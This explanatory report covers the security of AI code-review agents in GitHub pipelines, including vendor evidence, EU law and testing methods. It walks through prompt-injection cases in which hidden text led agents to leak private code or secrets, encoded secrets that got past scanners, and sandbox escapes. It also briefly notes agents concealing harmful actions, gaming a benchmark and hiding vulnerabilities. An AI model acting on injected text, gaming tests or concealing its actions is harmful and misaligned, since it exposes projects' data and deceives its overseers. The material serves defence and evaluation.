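GitHub also decided to block the `pull_request_target` trigger by default in public repositories. GitHub's *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026) postponed the change by a month, to December 2. Owners can still explicitly allow the trigger, and the default does not apply to private repositories.

Some projects require a maintainer's approval only for runs triggered by first-time contributors. The *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, warns that an attacker can first submit a harmless typo fix and then send a malicious change that runs without approval. OWASP recommends requiring approval for all outside contributors. Other projects start the run when a maintainer adds a label such as "safe to test". GitHub Security Lab, GitHub's security research team, considers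 this only a temporary measure because the contributor can still change the code after the maintainer adds the label.

Trigger rules do not stop an attacker who has stolen a trusted account, or a maintainer who starts the tool on a stranger's text. Agentic Workflows therefore also filters what the agent reads. In public repositories, it passes on only content from owners, members and collaborators by default, according to GitHub's *Security Architecture*. The filter suits many maintenance tasks, but it removes the material that a reviewer of outside contributions needs.

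A read-only token prevents a hijacked tool from changing code, and a short-lived token soon becomes useless to a thief. Neither protects the data that the token can read while it is valid, and an injected instruction can take effect within seconds. Limiting what the token can read therefore matters as much as limiting how long it lasts. Projects can also turn off the checkout setting that leaves the token on disk, but GitHub Security Lab points out that other programs in the job may still be able to read the token from memory.

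Keeping secrets out of the analysis job leaves a hijacked tool with much less to steal, but the tool usually still needs a key to call its model. Agentic Workflows puts that key in a proxy, a separate program that receives the agent's requests and adds the key before forwarding them. GitHub warns that the proxy does not verify who is calling, so malicious code running beside the agent could presumably still use the model at the project's expense.

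Wiz advises projects not to run an AI action in the same workflow as steps that log in to cloud accounts, because those steps can leave login files behind. If the repository is private, the tool can still read its source code, however the project handles its keys.

### Controls on execution, networks and output

Running the tool in a container or on a temporary machine limits the damage from a command that an attacker gets it to run, because the command cannot directly reach a developer's other files or the company's internal network. Projects that supply their own runners have to set up this isolation themselves. GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* tells them to cut their runners off from internal resources and not to reuse them between runs.

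GitHub has also restricted the pipeline's cache, which the attacker used against Cline. Jobs that start through pull_request_target can now read the main branch's cache but not write to it, unless the owner overrides this. Even with isolation, an attacker can reach everything inside the container, and isolation can fail if a program outside the container later uses a file that the tool wrote.

An allowlist of network destinations blocks direct transfers to an attacker's server. In Agentic Workflows, the agent's web traffic goes through a proxy that permits only listed domains. GitHub's roadmap also includes a firewall outside the runner's virtual machine, where an intruder who controlled the runner could not change it.

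An allowlist does not prevent theft through a site on the list, such as github.com in the test against Copilot Agent. Many useful sites accept posts or uploads from anyone, and a rule that allows the whole domain allows the attacker's pages along with the project's.

The last control prevents the agent from publishing its own output. Agentic Workflows stores the agent's proposed comments and changes until the agent finishes. Fixed checks then limit their type and number, for example to three pull requests per run, and remove unwanted web addresses. A separate job with narrow write permissions publishes what remains. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), which covers this step, was still a working draft in October 2026.

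Before publication, the system also searches the files for the exact values of known secrets. An encoded copy, like the one that got past Copilot's scanner, would probably not match. Another AI agent then looks for leaks and malicious patches. It cannot write to the repository, but it uses the same AI engine as the first agent and reads output that the attacker may have influenced, so the same deception could work on both. Neither the fixed checks nor the AI check can reject a statement just because it is false.

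### A two-job design for strangers' pull requests

A common unsafe set-up puts the project's secrets and a contributor's code in the same job. The developer chooses the pull_request_target trigger because the tool needs a key. By default, this trigger runs the workflow and code from the project's main branch, so a stranger's code does not run with the secrets. But the developer then changes the checkout step to fetch the contributor's version and starts an agent that can run commands. The contributor's build scripts, settings and text can then influence a process that holds the project's secrets and a token with write access.

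Since June 2026, GitHub's checkout step has blocked the most common forms of this arrangement. Version 7 does not fetch code from a stranger's pull request into such a job unless the developer sets an option called allow-unsafe-pr-checkout. GitHub (2026) acknowledges that developers can still fetch the code with other commands, or use a different privileged trigger such as a comment on an issue. Workflows that pin an exact older version of the step need a manual upgrade to get this protection.

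GitHub Security Lab recommends splitting the handling of an outside contributor's code between two workflows. The first handles the code without access to secrets and saves its results in a file. The second reads that file and has permission to post. The lab designed this for ordinary builds and tests, but an AI reviewer can use the same arrangement.

The ordinary pull request trigger starts the analysis job. If the change comes from a stranger's fork, GitHub gives the job a read-only token and no secrets. The job fetches the change onto a fresh machine, where the tool can read the code and run analysers. An allowlist limits the job's connections to the package sources it needs and to a proxy that the project runs elsewhere. The proxy adds the model's API key to requests, accepts requests for only one model, and stops forwarding them when a spending limit is reached.

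When the tool finishes, the analysis job saves a report in a fixed format. Each finding has a file name, a line number, a category from a set list and a short explanation. Nothing else leaves the machine, which GitHub then discards.

The publishing job starts when the analysis job ends, and its instructions come from the main branch, so the contributor cannot edit them. The job can comment on pull requests but cannot approve them or change code. A script that uses no language model rejects entries that break the format or refer to files outside the change. It removes links and images and posts the rest as plain text.

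GitHub Security Lab's example passes the pull request number in the saved file, and a hijacked analysis job could change that number to make its comment appear on someone else's pull request. The script should therefore check with GitHub that the number matches the commit under review. It must also never run anything from the report or paste the report's text into a shell command, which was the mistake in the GitHub template that summarised issues.

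| | Common unsafe set-up | Two-job design |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | pull_request_target | Ordinary pull request trigger, then a separate publishing job |
| Where the stranger's code goes | Into the job that holds the secrets | Only into the analysis job |
| Repository token | Often able to change code | Read-only for analysis, comments only for publishing |
| Who posts the review | The agent | A fixed script |
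| What a hijacked tool can take | Secrets and anything the token can read | Public code and part of the model budget |
| What a hijacked tool can change | Code, releases and comments | The contents of the report |

The last two rows assume a public repository. If the repository is private, the analysis job holds private code, so the project needs a tighter network list and should show the report only to people who can already read the repository.

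GitHub Security Lab acknowledges that using two workflows adds overhead. It calls pull_request_target a logical shortcut for a workflow that only comments and never fetches the contributor's code. It also says that treating that code as passive data, such as by searching it for a word, is generally safe. This advice suits conventional programs, but a language model can follow instructions in a file that nobody executes. Giving an AI reviewer secrets is therefore not safe just because it "only reads" the code.

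### Private data in a public comment

In July 2026, the security company Noma Security demonstrated an attack it called GitLost against a workflow built with GitHub Agentic Workflows. When someone assigned an issue, the agent read its title and text and posted a comment. The agent could also read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones. Hidden instructions in a public issue led it to reveal private data in a public comment, according to InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026).

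GitHub's separation of reading from writing could not prevent this leak, because the workflow permitted comments and the agent already had the private data. A search for known keys would not detect ordinary private text. The workflow contained all three parts of Willison's trifecta, and removing the agent's access to private repositories would have stopped the attack. GitHub now tells users that custom steps and integrations need a separate security review. A review is sensible for read permissions too.

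One vendor patch does not always fix such a problem. According to Underhill, Anthropic released several patches while dealing with Meged's attack on Claude Code's default workflow, and eventually assigned it CVE-2026-54316. A team that relies on one vendor fix without also limiting the job's permissions could be exposed again by the next variant.

### Pillar Security's sandbox findings

Sandboxes on developers' machines have failed in a different way. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026), written for Pillar Security, reports seven findings in four coding tools. In almost every case, the agent wrote a file that it was allowed to write, and a trusted program outside the sandbox later ran or loaded that file, so the agent did not have to break the sandbox.

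| Weakness | Tools affected | Response by 20 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The sandbox allowed everything except a list of known dangers | Antigravity | Google accepted the report but downgraded it as difficult to exploit |
| Programs outside the sandbox acted on project files that the agent could change | Cursor (three findings), Antigravity (one) | Cursor fixed all three; Google downgraded its one |
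| The tool approved a command by its name and ignored what its options could do | Codex | OpenAI fixed it in version 0.95.0 |
| The agent could give work to a powerful background service outside the sandbox | Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI | Fixed |

In Google's view, an attacker targeting Antigravity, its AI code editor, would first need to trick the user or get them to trust a malicious repository. That requirement lowers the risk for developers who open only their own projects, but less so for someone who uses the tool to inspect a stranger's repository.

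Pillar sells software that monitors the kind of handover between programs it describes, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. But the fixes from Cursor and OpenAI confirm that several of the weaknesses were real. The researchers recommend using a sandbox that denies everything by default, judging commands by their full effects, and requiring approval before an agent changes files that can start other programs.

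The findings also give a reason to review untrusted code on a temporary machine. A developer's computer has an editor, extensions and background services that constantly read project files. A fresh runner has fewer such programs, and keeping only a fixed-format report discards most of the files that could cause trouble later. That protection is lost if the next job reuses the folder or someone downloads it to a laptop.

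Buyers should also check whether the sandbox is switched on. Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta* reports that the sandbox in the open-source agent OpenClaw is optional, and that OpenClaw's documentation describes it as "not a perfect security boundary".

### Lost context, failed builds and habitual approval

Each of these controls can make the tool less useful. A reviewer that cannot search the web may not know about a new software version, and one that cannot open the issue tracker may not know why a change is necessary. According to GitHub's *Security Best Practices*, Agentic Workflows by default does not run at all on pull requests from outside copies of a repository. An open-source project that wants AI reviews of strangers' work has to override this protection, and should do so only after removing secrets and private data from the job.

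Builds may fail if the network allowlist omits a package source or if the tests need a password for a private one. GitHub describes a "fundamental trade-off between security and utility" in running agents without access to secrets, because coding work needs compilers, scripts and other tools. As a compromise, GitHub gives the agent read-only access to much of the runner's file system and hides selected folders. This keeps more builds working, but the project has to trust that GitHub has hidden everything sensitive.

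Blocking a trigger can also break existing workflows. Before a new rule takes effect, GitHub lets administrators see which runs it would have stopped, so they can repair the affected workflows first. Allowing every blocked run instead would restore the original danger.

Requiring human approval causes delays. GitHub automatically holds some suspicious workflow runs until a repository owner approves them, according to TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them*. On a small project, an honest contributor may have to wait until a volunteer has time to review the run.

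If a tool asks for approval too often, people may stop reading the requests. Meta says a system can follow the Rule of Two and still fail, for example when a user blindly confirms a warning. This weakens the rule's main exception, because a person who approves everything adds little protection to an agent with all three properties. Claude Code's auto mode avoids many prompts, but its classifier can also make mistakes, as the AI Now Institute's test showed.

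Good isolation can reduce how often a person has to approve the tool's actions. If a command runs on a temporary machine with no secrets and almost no network access, the tool can usually run it without asking. The project can then reserve human approval for actions with lasting effects, such as merging a change or sending private code to a new service. The approval request should show the exact action and destination, because a general question about whether to continue doesn't give the person the information needed to decide.

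### False reports from a contained tool

In the two-job design, an attacker who controls the analysis job cannot steal the project's keys but can still write "no problems found" in the report. The publishing script can check the report's format and confirm that a cited file and line exist, but it cannot detect a missed vulnerability or verify that a reported flaw is real.

Meta treats misinformation in an agent's response as one of the less serious results of prompt injection. That may often be right for an email assistant, but a code review tool's response is what the customer pays for, and a false one can lead the project to publish vulnerable software. Shortening token lifetimes or further restricting network access does not make the response more accurate, and the loss of context can make it less accurate.

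A project can still protect other evidence from the AI tool by running a conventional analyser and security tests in separate jobs and publishing their results directly. The language model then cannot dismiss those results in its summary, and they remain available even if its own report is empty.

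## What certificates, contracts and standards show

Customers can limit what a tool reaches on their own machines, but they can't inspect the vendor's internal operations. To judge a hosted service, or the company behind an installed tool, they rely mostly on documents the vendor supplies. Each document covers particular systems at a particular time, so customers who check only that it exists may learn nothing about the systems that handle their code.

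### What each kind of evidence covers

| Evidence | Author | Period | What it establishes | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 report | An accounting firm that the vendor pays | One day (Type 1) or several months (Type 2) | The vendor had certain security routines and, in Type 2, followed them | Systems and subcontractors outside the audit |
| ISO/IEC 27001 certificate | A certification body that the vendor pays | Three years, with yearly checks | The vendor has a process for managing security risks | Whether a given product is secure |
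| Penetration test | A security firm, usually hired by the vendor | Often a few weeks | Which flaws the testers found in the agreed systems | Anything out of scope or changed since |
| Component list (SBOM) | The vendor, usually with an automated tool | One release | Which outside software the product contains | How the product uses that software |
| Signed build | The vendor or its build system | One release | The file comes from the key's holder and nobody has altered it since | Malicious code added before signing |
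| Bug bounty | The vendor, with outside researchers | Continuous | Researchers have a way to report flaws and may earn money | How hard anyone has looked |
| Published injection tests | Usually the model's developer | One model version | How often the chosen attacks worked on the model | The tool built around the model |

In a SOC 2 audit, the vendor describes its own system, and the auditor checks samples of the controls that protect it. The audit must cover security, and the vendor decides whether to add availability, confidentiality, privacy or processing integrity. Processing integrity concerns whether a system handles data completely and correctly, which a buyer might mistake for the quality of the findings. An auditor does not measure how many vulnerabilities the model misses. The report may also leave out subcontractors' controls, including those of the model supplier that receives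 the code.

In its statement about the break-in by Kudelski Security's researchers, CodeRabbit named SOC 2 Type 2 among the standards it would continue to meet. It gave no dates or scope for any audit, so readers cannot tell whether an auditor had ever examined the sandbox. An audit based on samples could easily miss a single analyser running outside the sandbox.

An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate may apply to only one office or product, so the buyer should read its scope and ask which controls the vendor has excluded. A newer standard, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how a company manages AI. Certification to this standard shows that the company has a process for handling AI risks, but it is weak evidence that any one tool is accurate.

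The value of a penetration test depends on what the vendor let the testers attack. A buyer can ask whether the testers submitted a hostile pull request, because a test of the login page and dashboard would have missed the route into CodeRabbit.

A component list lets customers look up which products contain a common library when someone discovers a flaw in it. Such a list would not have exposed CodeRabbit's mistake, because RuboCop would have appeared on it as a legitimate program, with no sign that it was running in the wrong place. A hosted service may also change its components many times between the customer's review and the contract's renewal.

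CodeRabbit's disclosure programme worked to the extent that the researchers used it to report the RuboCop flaw. CodeRabbit says it normally sends a first response in under 24 hours and resolves reports within seven days. But rewards vary widely. Anthropic paid $100 for Comment and Control, and a skilled researcher who saw that might reasonably work on something else.

Developers often publish the results of prompt injection tests in a system card, a document about a model's abilities and risks. *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* reports that one of the three vendors affected by Comment and Control had predicted the weakness in its system card. Buyers should read system cards for their warnings as well as their scores. The scores may not carry over to a review tool with different permissions. A test of whether a model follows hidden commands also does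 not measure whether a false explanation can make it drop a finding.

### Standards and official guidance

The 2022 Secure Software Development Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes practices for protecting code and build systems, checking software before release and responding to vulnerabilities. A 2024 profile extends the framework to AI models, with practices such as protecting model weights and checking training data for tampering. NIST does not certify companies, so a vendor's claim to follow the framework usually rests on its own assessment.

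SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is narrower and easier to check. At build level 1, the producer supplies provenance, a record of how it built a package. At level 2, a hosted build service creates and signs that record. At level 3, the service also prevents builds from influencing one another and prevents build steps the project controls from accessing the signing key.

SLSA Build Level 3 forbids one build from planting false entries in a cache that another build uses. The attacker used this method to move from Cline's issue bot to its publishing credentials. Level 3 would have helped much less with Amazon Q, because Amazon built that release from its own repository after the attacker's commit was in it. An accurate build record could therefore have accompanied a malicious extension. SLSA's build levels also apply to packages that customers can download and check, but a customer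 of a hosted reviewer never receives the program that runs on the vendor's servers and so cannot check it this way.

OWASP published a list of ten risks for AI agents in December 2025. OWASP (2025) matches several entries to real cases, including hidden prompts that made assistants leak data and the Amazon Q attack, which it classes as tool misuse. The list is useful for planning a review, but AI Era's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications (ASI Top 10)* points out that it has no certification scheme, audit procedure or testable set of controls. A vendor that claims to "comply" with the list therefore needs to explain what it did and who checked.

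Governments give the most cautious advice. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, tells organisations never to give AI agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data, and to use them only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Read literally, this would rule out an agent that reviews a company's confidential code, and certainly one that can also merge changes. Many companies already use agents more widely than this advice allows.

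The agencies recommend that buyers consult US guidance on component lists, allow only approved versions of an agent's tools, and keep a way to return to an earlier version. They also warn that an agent may hide vulnerabilities it finds, and that models often make mistakes that look plausible. The remedies they propose include adversarial testing and human approval, but the agencies do not specify how accurate a code reviewer must be. They acknowledge that the relevant standards are immature.

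| Standard or guidance | Data theft | Tampered releases | Unreliable findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework and AI profile | Protection of code, development systems and model weights | Protected builds and a way to verify releases | Testing of software and models, with no target for code review |
| SLSA build levels | Not covered | Main purpose | Not covered |
| OWASP's agentic list | Hijacked goals, misused tools and excessive privileges | Compromised components and tools | Misplaced human trust in agents |
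| Six-agency guidance | Limited access, isolation and logs | Trusted sources and approved versions | Warnings about errors and deception, general testing |

None of the four sets a minimum detection rate or a maximum false positive rate for an AI code analysis tool, or requires a test against an adaptive attacker. A vendor could therefore follow all four and still sell a tool that approves vulnerable code.

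Buyers can use official guidance to question vendors, even where it sets no minimum standard for passing. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026) has an appendix of security questions for AI vendors. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations* is also meant to help customers decide what to ask and require of a vendor.

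### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security duties for manufacturers of "products with digital elements", which include software. Most of these duties begin on 11 December 2027. By December 2026, only two parts applied. The rules for the bodies that will assess products had applied since June, and the manufacturers' reporting duties in Article 14 had applied since 11 September.

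A manufacturer must report any vulnerability in its product that attackers are actively exploiting, and any severe incident that affects the product's security. Reports go to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available for a vulnerability, or within one month of the fuller notification for an incident.

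The manufacturer must also inform affected users, though the act sets no deadline in hours for this. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, the reporting duties cover products already on the market before the act applied and continue after a manufacturer stops supporting a product.

An incident counts as severe if, among other things, it leads to malicious code running in the product or on a user's systems. The altered Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace appeared seven weeks after the reporting duty began and seems to fit that description. It is less clear whether Cursor, Anthropic or both had to report it. Customers can't check whether either company did, because notifications go to authorities, not the public. Authorities also have limited means of checking whether reports are on time, because as of 11 September the reporting platform did not record when a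 manufacturer became aware of an exploited vulnerability, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026).

The duty to report active exploitation would generally not apply to a flaw that only a researcher has exploited, with permission or on test accounts. Even if the duty had existed in 2025 and covered hosted services, it would therefore probably not have required an earlier announcement of the CodeRabbit flaw.

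The EU Cyber Resilience Act mostly does not cover AI code analysis tools that run as remote services. In guidance adopted on 27 July 2026, the European Commission distinguishes software that a user obtains and operates from software that runs remotely and that the user only accesses. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the second kind is generally outside the act. A reviewer that customers connect to their GitHub account without installing a program appears to belong to the second kind.

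An editor extension or command-line agent appears to fall under the act if a company supplies it commercially in the EU. The act then also covers the product's "remote data processing", meaning processing done at a distance with software that the manufacturer designed or had designed for it, and without which the product could not perform one of its functions. The servers on which Cursor assembles prompts for its editor seem to meet that test. A model that another company developed independently does not, because the act excludes cloud services designed outside the manufacturer's responsibility. Anthropic's model service could therefore be covered as part of Claude Code but not when it serves another company's editor.

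Pipeline actions are harder to classify. Many are free and open source, which usually exempts software from the Cyber Resilience Act, but the exemption can be lost if the publisher uses the software to make money from another service. An action that sends every review to its publisher's paid model might lose the exemption this way. The guidance is not binding, and the European Commission wrote in its March draft, *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively.

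The act leaves hosted services to the NIS2 Directive, which applies to cloud providers of medium size and above. A small start-up that offers its code review tool only as a hosted service could therefore fall outside both laws while having access to thousands of repositories.

From December 2027, manufacturers in scope must test their products regularly, disclose the vulnerabilities they have fixed and draw up a component list that includes at least the direct dependencies, though they do not have to publish the list. Breaches of the main duties, including reporting, can bring fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but the article on fines is not among the parts that took effect early. As of July 2026, manufacturers had no officially recognised technical standard they could follow to be presumed compliant, so a vendor that advertises compliance in 2026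 is mostly giving its own reading of future requirements.

### Flaws without a public record

When a flaw receives a CVE or an entry in an advisory database, automated tools can compare the affected versions with those a project uses and warn its developers. Google's advisory on Gemini CLI, for example, let a team that had pinned an older version find out it needed to upgrade.

The three vendors affected by Comment and Control apparently assigned no CVEs and published no advisories, according to VibecodedThis in *Researchers Hijacked Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and GitHub Copilot Using GitHub Comments*. SecurityV0 (2026) also found no CVEs but wrote that the vendors had used their "bug-bounty or advisory channels", which leaves some doubt about whether they published advisories. Both are minor sites that wrote in the weeks after the disclosure, so their accounts are weaker evidence than a search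 of the vendors' own records and cannot rule out a later entry.

Such flaws are not inherently unsuitable for a CVE. Anthropic later assigned one to Elad Meged's similar attack on Claude Code's default workflow.

Without an entry in a vulnerability database, a team that pins Claude Code Security Review to an old version may never learn that a newer one blocks the command used in the attack. The team's automated checks would report no known vulnerabilities, which it could mistake for evidence of safety. Only people who reread the documentation would see Anthropic's new warnings. Pinning therefore works best when someone is also assigned to read release notes and security news for each pinned tool.

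Customers of a hosted service need to know when their code or credentials were exposed, so that they can replace the credentials and search their records for misuse. CodeRabbit's customers had to wait almost seven months for that information about the RuboCop flaw, and some logs may no longer have existed by then. Vendors sometimes conclude that they have nothing to announce because customers of a hosted service have no version to upgrade. CodeRabbit's statement about the flaw mentions no CVE.

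Errors in the findings are even less likely to be recorded. A project that relied on CodeRabbit while it had the pipeline bug that Alexopoulos and colleagues found might want to repeat those reviews, but the CVE catalogue was not designed to list periods when a tool's reviews were unreliable.

### Terms to put in the contract

A contract can require some of what the standards and the law leave out. Its retention clause should set a time limit for each type of data held, including source code, prompts, indexes, saved copies, logs and findings. The contract should also treat collection, storage and training as separate permissions, which the settings in Grok Build and ZCode did not do.

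The vendor should name every subcontractor that receives code, state what each one keeps, and give notice before adding another. Notice is of little use if the customer has no right to object or leave. The vendor also needs matching terms with its subcontractors, since it cannot promise that a model supplier will delete code if the supplier has not agreed to do so.

If a breach notice clause covers only confirmed theft of customer data, a vendor in CodeRabbit's position could argue that it had nothing to report. A better clause also covers any flaw that exposed the customer's code or credentials, whether or not anyone is known to have exploited it. The clause could use the act's limits of 24 and 72 hours. The notice should include the dates of exposure and the credentials to replace.

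Deletion should cover backups, indexes and subcontractors' copies. The vendor should keep its access logs until the customer has received the relevant entries. A ZCode customer had to ask for such logs after the uploads.

Few vendors will let every small customer inspect their offices. Audit access can instead mean the full SOC 2 report, a summary of the latest penetration test and records of when the vendor's app read the customer's repositories. The contract should also let the customer attack its own installation using test data, because a vendor's standard terms may forbid security testing.

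The last term is notice of changes to the model. It should also cover changes to the model's supplier, the tool's standing instructions, its permissions and the systems it can query, since any of these can alter the findings or give the tool more access. The Cyber Resilience Act may treat an update as a new product if it brings security risks that the manufacturer did not foresee, but it contains no general duty to tell customers about a new model. Ideally, the customer can keep the old version for a few weeks while repeating its tests. With a product like Copilot code review, which offers no choice of model, the most a customer can realistically ask for is the date of each change.

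## Testing a tool before and after adoption

Before giving a tool real access, a customer can attack its own installation with invented data to see how the tool behaves on a particular project with particular settings. Certificates and contracts don't show this. The customer lists what the tool can access, writes down the worst credible outcome of each permission, tests for those outcomes in a copy of a repository, and then accepts, restricts or rejects the tool.

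### Permissions, data flows and worst outcomes

*Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* examined 1,033 AI-assisted actions and recorded where outside text enters the prompt, what later steps do with the model's output, what the agent can do, and who can start it. A buyer can list the same details for a tool and, if it is a hosted service, should add every company that receives the code. The buyer should base the list on the permissions actually granted, because the product page may describe a different set-up.

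An outcome is credible if someone who controls the tool could cause it using only the permissions the tool already has. Before seeing any test results, the buyer should also decide which ones would rule out the current set-up.

| What the tool can do | Worst credible outcome | Test | Result that rules out the set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read private code and open web pages | An outsider obtains the code | Put marked text in a private file and submit a hostile pull request | Marked text reaches a destination not on the approved list |
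| Use a secret in its job | A thief logs in to another system | Replace the secret with a fake one | The fake secret appears in any output, or someone uses it |
| Change branches | A release contains an attacker's code | Ask the tool, in a stranger's text, to edit a release script | Any edit the user did not request |
| Approve pull requests | A vulnerability is merged unseen | Submit a known vulnerability with a reassuring description | An approval that counts towards merging |
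| Only post comments | A real vulnerability goes unreported | Review the same code with different descriptions | More lost findings than the team's limit |

The list should include notes that the team's own agents leave for one another. In ten projects, Nakibly and Babo found 47 hidden markers that recorded approvals or bypassed checks. Anyone who can comment could imitate such a marker, so the buyer should test whether the tool acts on a forged one.

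The likelihood of an attack depends on the project. Hidden attacks are rare on GitHub, but more than half of those that Nakibly and Babo found targeted a maintainer's triage, review or pipeline agent. A public project that runs such an agent on strangers' text is therefore more exposed than a small private one, although a stolen key could do as much harm to either.

### A test repository with fake secrets

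The test repository should have the same workflow, triggers and permissions as the real one. If the buyer does not yet trust the vendor with its source code, it can use an open-source project of similar size and language. The tester needs one account that owns the repository and another with no special rights, to act as an outsider. The tester should replace every real secret with a fake one that has the same name and is stored in the same place.

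Tests should run the real product on the real platform, because simulated runners missed most of the attacks that worked in live tests by Isbarov and colleagues. Using a new repository for each run prevents leftover comments or cached files from affecting the next one.

Each fake secret should be unique to its location and run, so that a leaked copy can be traced to its source. In *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested OpenClaw and two related agents this way, planting marked credentials before each run and then searching nine kinds of output, including replies, outgoing messages, stored memory and logs. For a code analysis tool, the search should cover review comments, job logs, commits, caches and web requests, including the addresses of images.

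A search for the exact secret will miss an encoded copy. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (Chauhan and Revankar, 2026) compared several ways of detecting leaked credentials, and plain text matching performed worst. The tester should therefore also search for common encodings, and use some fake keys that raise an alarm when anyone tries to log in with them, since this works no matter how the thief disguised the key.

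### Three separate measurements

The buyer should measure data theft, forbidden actions and lost findings separately, because a tool can do well on one and badly on another. A single security score would hide these differences.

To measure data theft, the tester counts the runs in which marked data reaches a destination the buyer has not approved. Source code counts as a leak if it appears in a public comment, but not if it is sent in a request to the agreed model supplier.

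To see whether the tool took a forbidden action, the tester should check the repository and the platform's records rather than rely on the tool's own account. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which a successful attack had to make an agent take a harmful action and conceal it from the user. In one example, the attack had to make a shopping assistant post a one-star review while telling the user that it had posted five stars. The tester should also record attempts at forbidden actions that a sandbox or missing permission blocked, because they show that an attacker could steer the model even though the containment worked.

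To test for lost findings, the tester submits the same vulnerable change several times and alters only the surrounding text. Melo, Fogliato and colleagues (2026) did this with 15 kinds of description in *SEVRA-BENCH*. The most effective included claims that the reviewer could not check from the change itself, such as an earlier approval. In over 80% of the cases where a claim of prior approval got a change past the model GLM-5, the model rejected the identical code under other descriptions. A buyer's test should therefore include at least one claim of this kind.

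A rejection should count as a detection only if the tool identifies the right fault. Melo and colleagues measured this separately and found that Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 gave a security reason for only 30% and 20%, respectively, of changes that made a program use memory it had already released. These figures somewhat understate what the models detected, because they often described the memory error correctly without explaining how an attacker could use it. For a buyer, identifying the correct line and fault should be enough.

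The tester should also act as an adaptive attacker, revising both the text and the code. The tester must then check that an exploit still works on the approved version, because the revisions may have fixed the vulnerability. In the October 2026 study by Gong and colleagues, 26 of the 33 successful code revisions against Sonnet 5 came within three rounds, so a three-round test can find most of what a five-round test would. Some tools need longer tests. When Alexopoulos and colleagues tested CodeRabbit, 10 of 16 attacks had succeeded after two revisions and 15 had succeeded after ten.

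### Controls, repeats and version records

Every attack test needs a matching control run without the attack. In the code review task of *LongPIBench* (2026), a set of prompt injection tests, one model did what the attacker wanted in 27% of cases, both with a simple attack and with none. Without the control run, the attack would have appeared to work more than a quarter of the time.

Each vulnerable change also needs a version containing the developers' repair. A tool that flags everything would find every vulnerability, and only the repaired versions would reveal its false alarms. The test also needs ordinary tasks, because a tool that refuses to answer can't leak anything but is useless.

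Repeated runs show how much a tool's verdicts vary when nothing has changed. Thornton tested each combination only once. With deceptive comments added, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 lost 12 detections and gained 17, so 29 of 100 verdicts changed, although the overall detection rate moved by only five percentage points. Running the uncommented code twice would have shown how many of those changes were due to chance.

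The record for each run should include the versions of the tool and model, the prompt, the settings, the permissions and the date. In *Beyond the Payload* (2026), an attack planted in a test file succeeded in 51.3% of runs when GPT-5.4 worked inside OpenAI's Codex, but in 11.8% when the same model worked inside another agent, OpenCode. Replacing GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5 in Codex lowered the rate only to 45.0%. Testing the model alone would therefore reveal little about either product. Niu and colleagues found that how much a safer program helps also depends on the model. A hardened program related to OpenClaw cut the attack success rate against GPT-5.4 from 70% to 22%, but hardly changed the rate against Claude Opus 4.6, which was already near 22%.

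A tool can score too high on tests built from published vulnerabilities if it has had access to the answers. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that GPT-5 had solved a security challenge by downloading a published solution. A buyer can reduce this problem by including past bugs from its own code that were never made public. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) also recommends hiding random values in places that a tool has no legitimate reason to read. If one of these values appears in the tool's output, the score is invalid.

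A reasonable first test of the findings might use 50 vulnerable changes and their 50 repaired versions, each reviewed three times with each of three descriptions, for a total of 900 reviews. These would cost about $170 in Copilot's cheapest tier, $1,060 in the middle one and $7,110 in the most expensive, based on GitHub's estimated median costs. Checking the answers by hand will probably cost more than the cheaper reviews.

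### What a clean result shows

If an attack fails in all 100 runs, its true success rate could still be about 3%. If the runs are independent and the success rate is *p*, the chance of 100 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is 2.95%. Any higher rate would produce 100 failures less than 5% of the time, so the upper limit is about 3% at 95% confidence.

If every test run is clean, dividing three by the number of runs gives an approximate upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence. For 20 clean runs, this shortcut gives 15%, while the exact limit is about 14%. Ruling out a failure rate of 1% takes 299 clean runs.

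The usual interval, the average plus or minus two standard errors, doesn't work when a test records zero failures, because it gives a failure rate of exactly 0% with no uncertainty. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using it with fewer than a few hundred cases. Gong and colleagues used the Wilson interval, which gives sensible limits for small samples and for counts of zero.

The limit of 3% also assumes 100 independent runs. Running 20 attacks five times each provides less evidence, because an attack that failed once will probably fail again. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found a typical correlation of 0.744 between runs of the same coding problem. If attacks behaved similarly, those 100 runs would be equivalent to about 25 independent ones, and the limit after a clean result would be roughly 11%. With a fixed budget, testing more kinds of attack is usually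 better than repeating each one more often.

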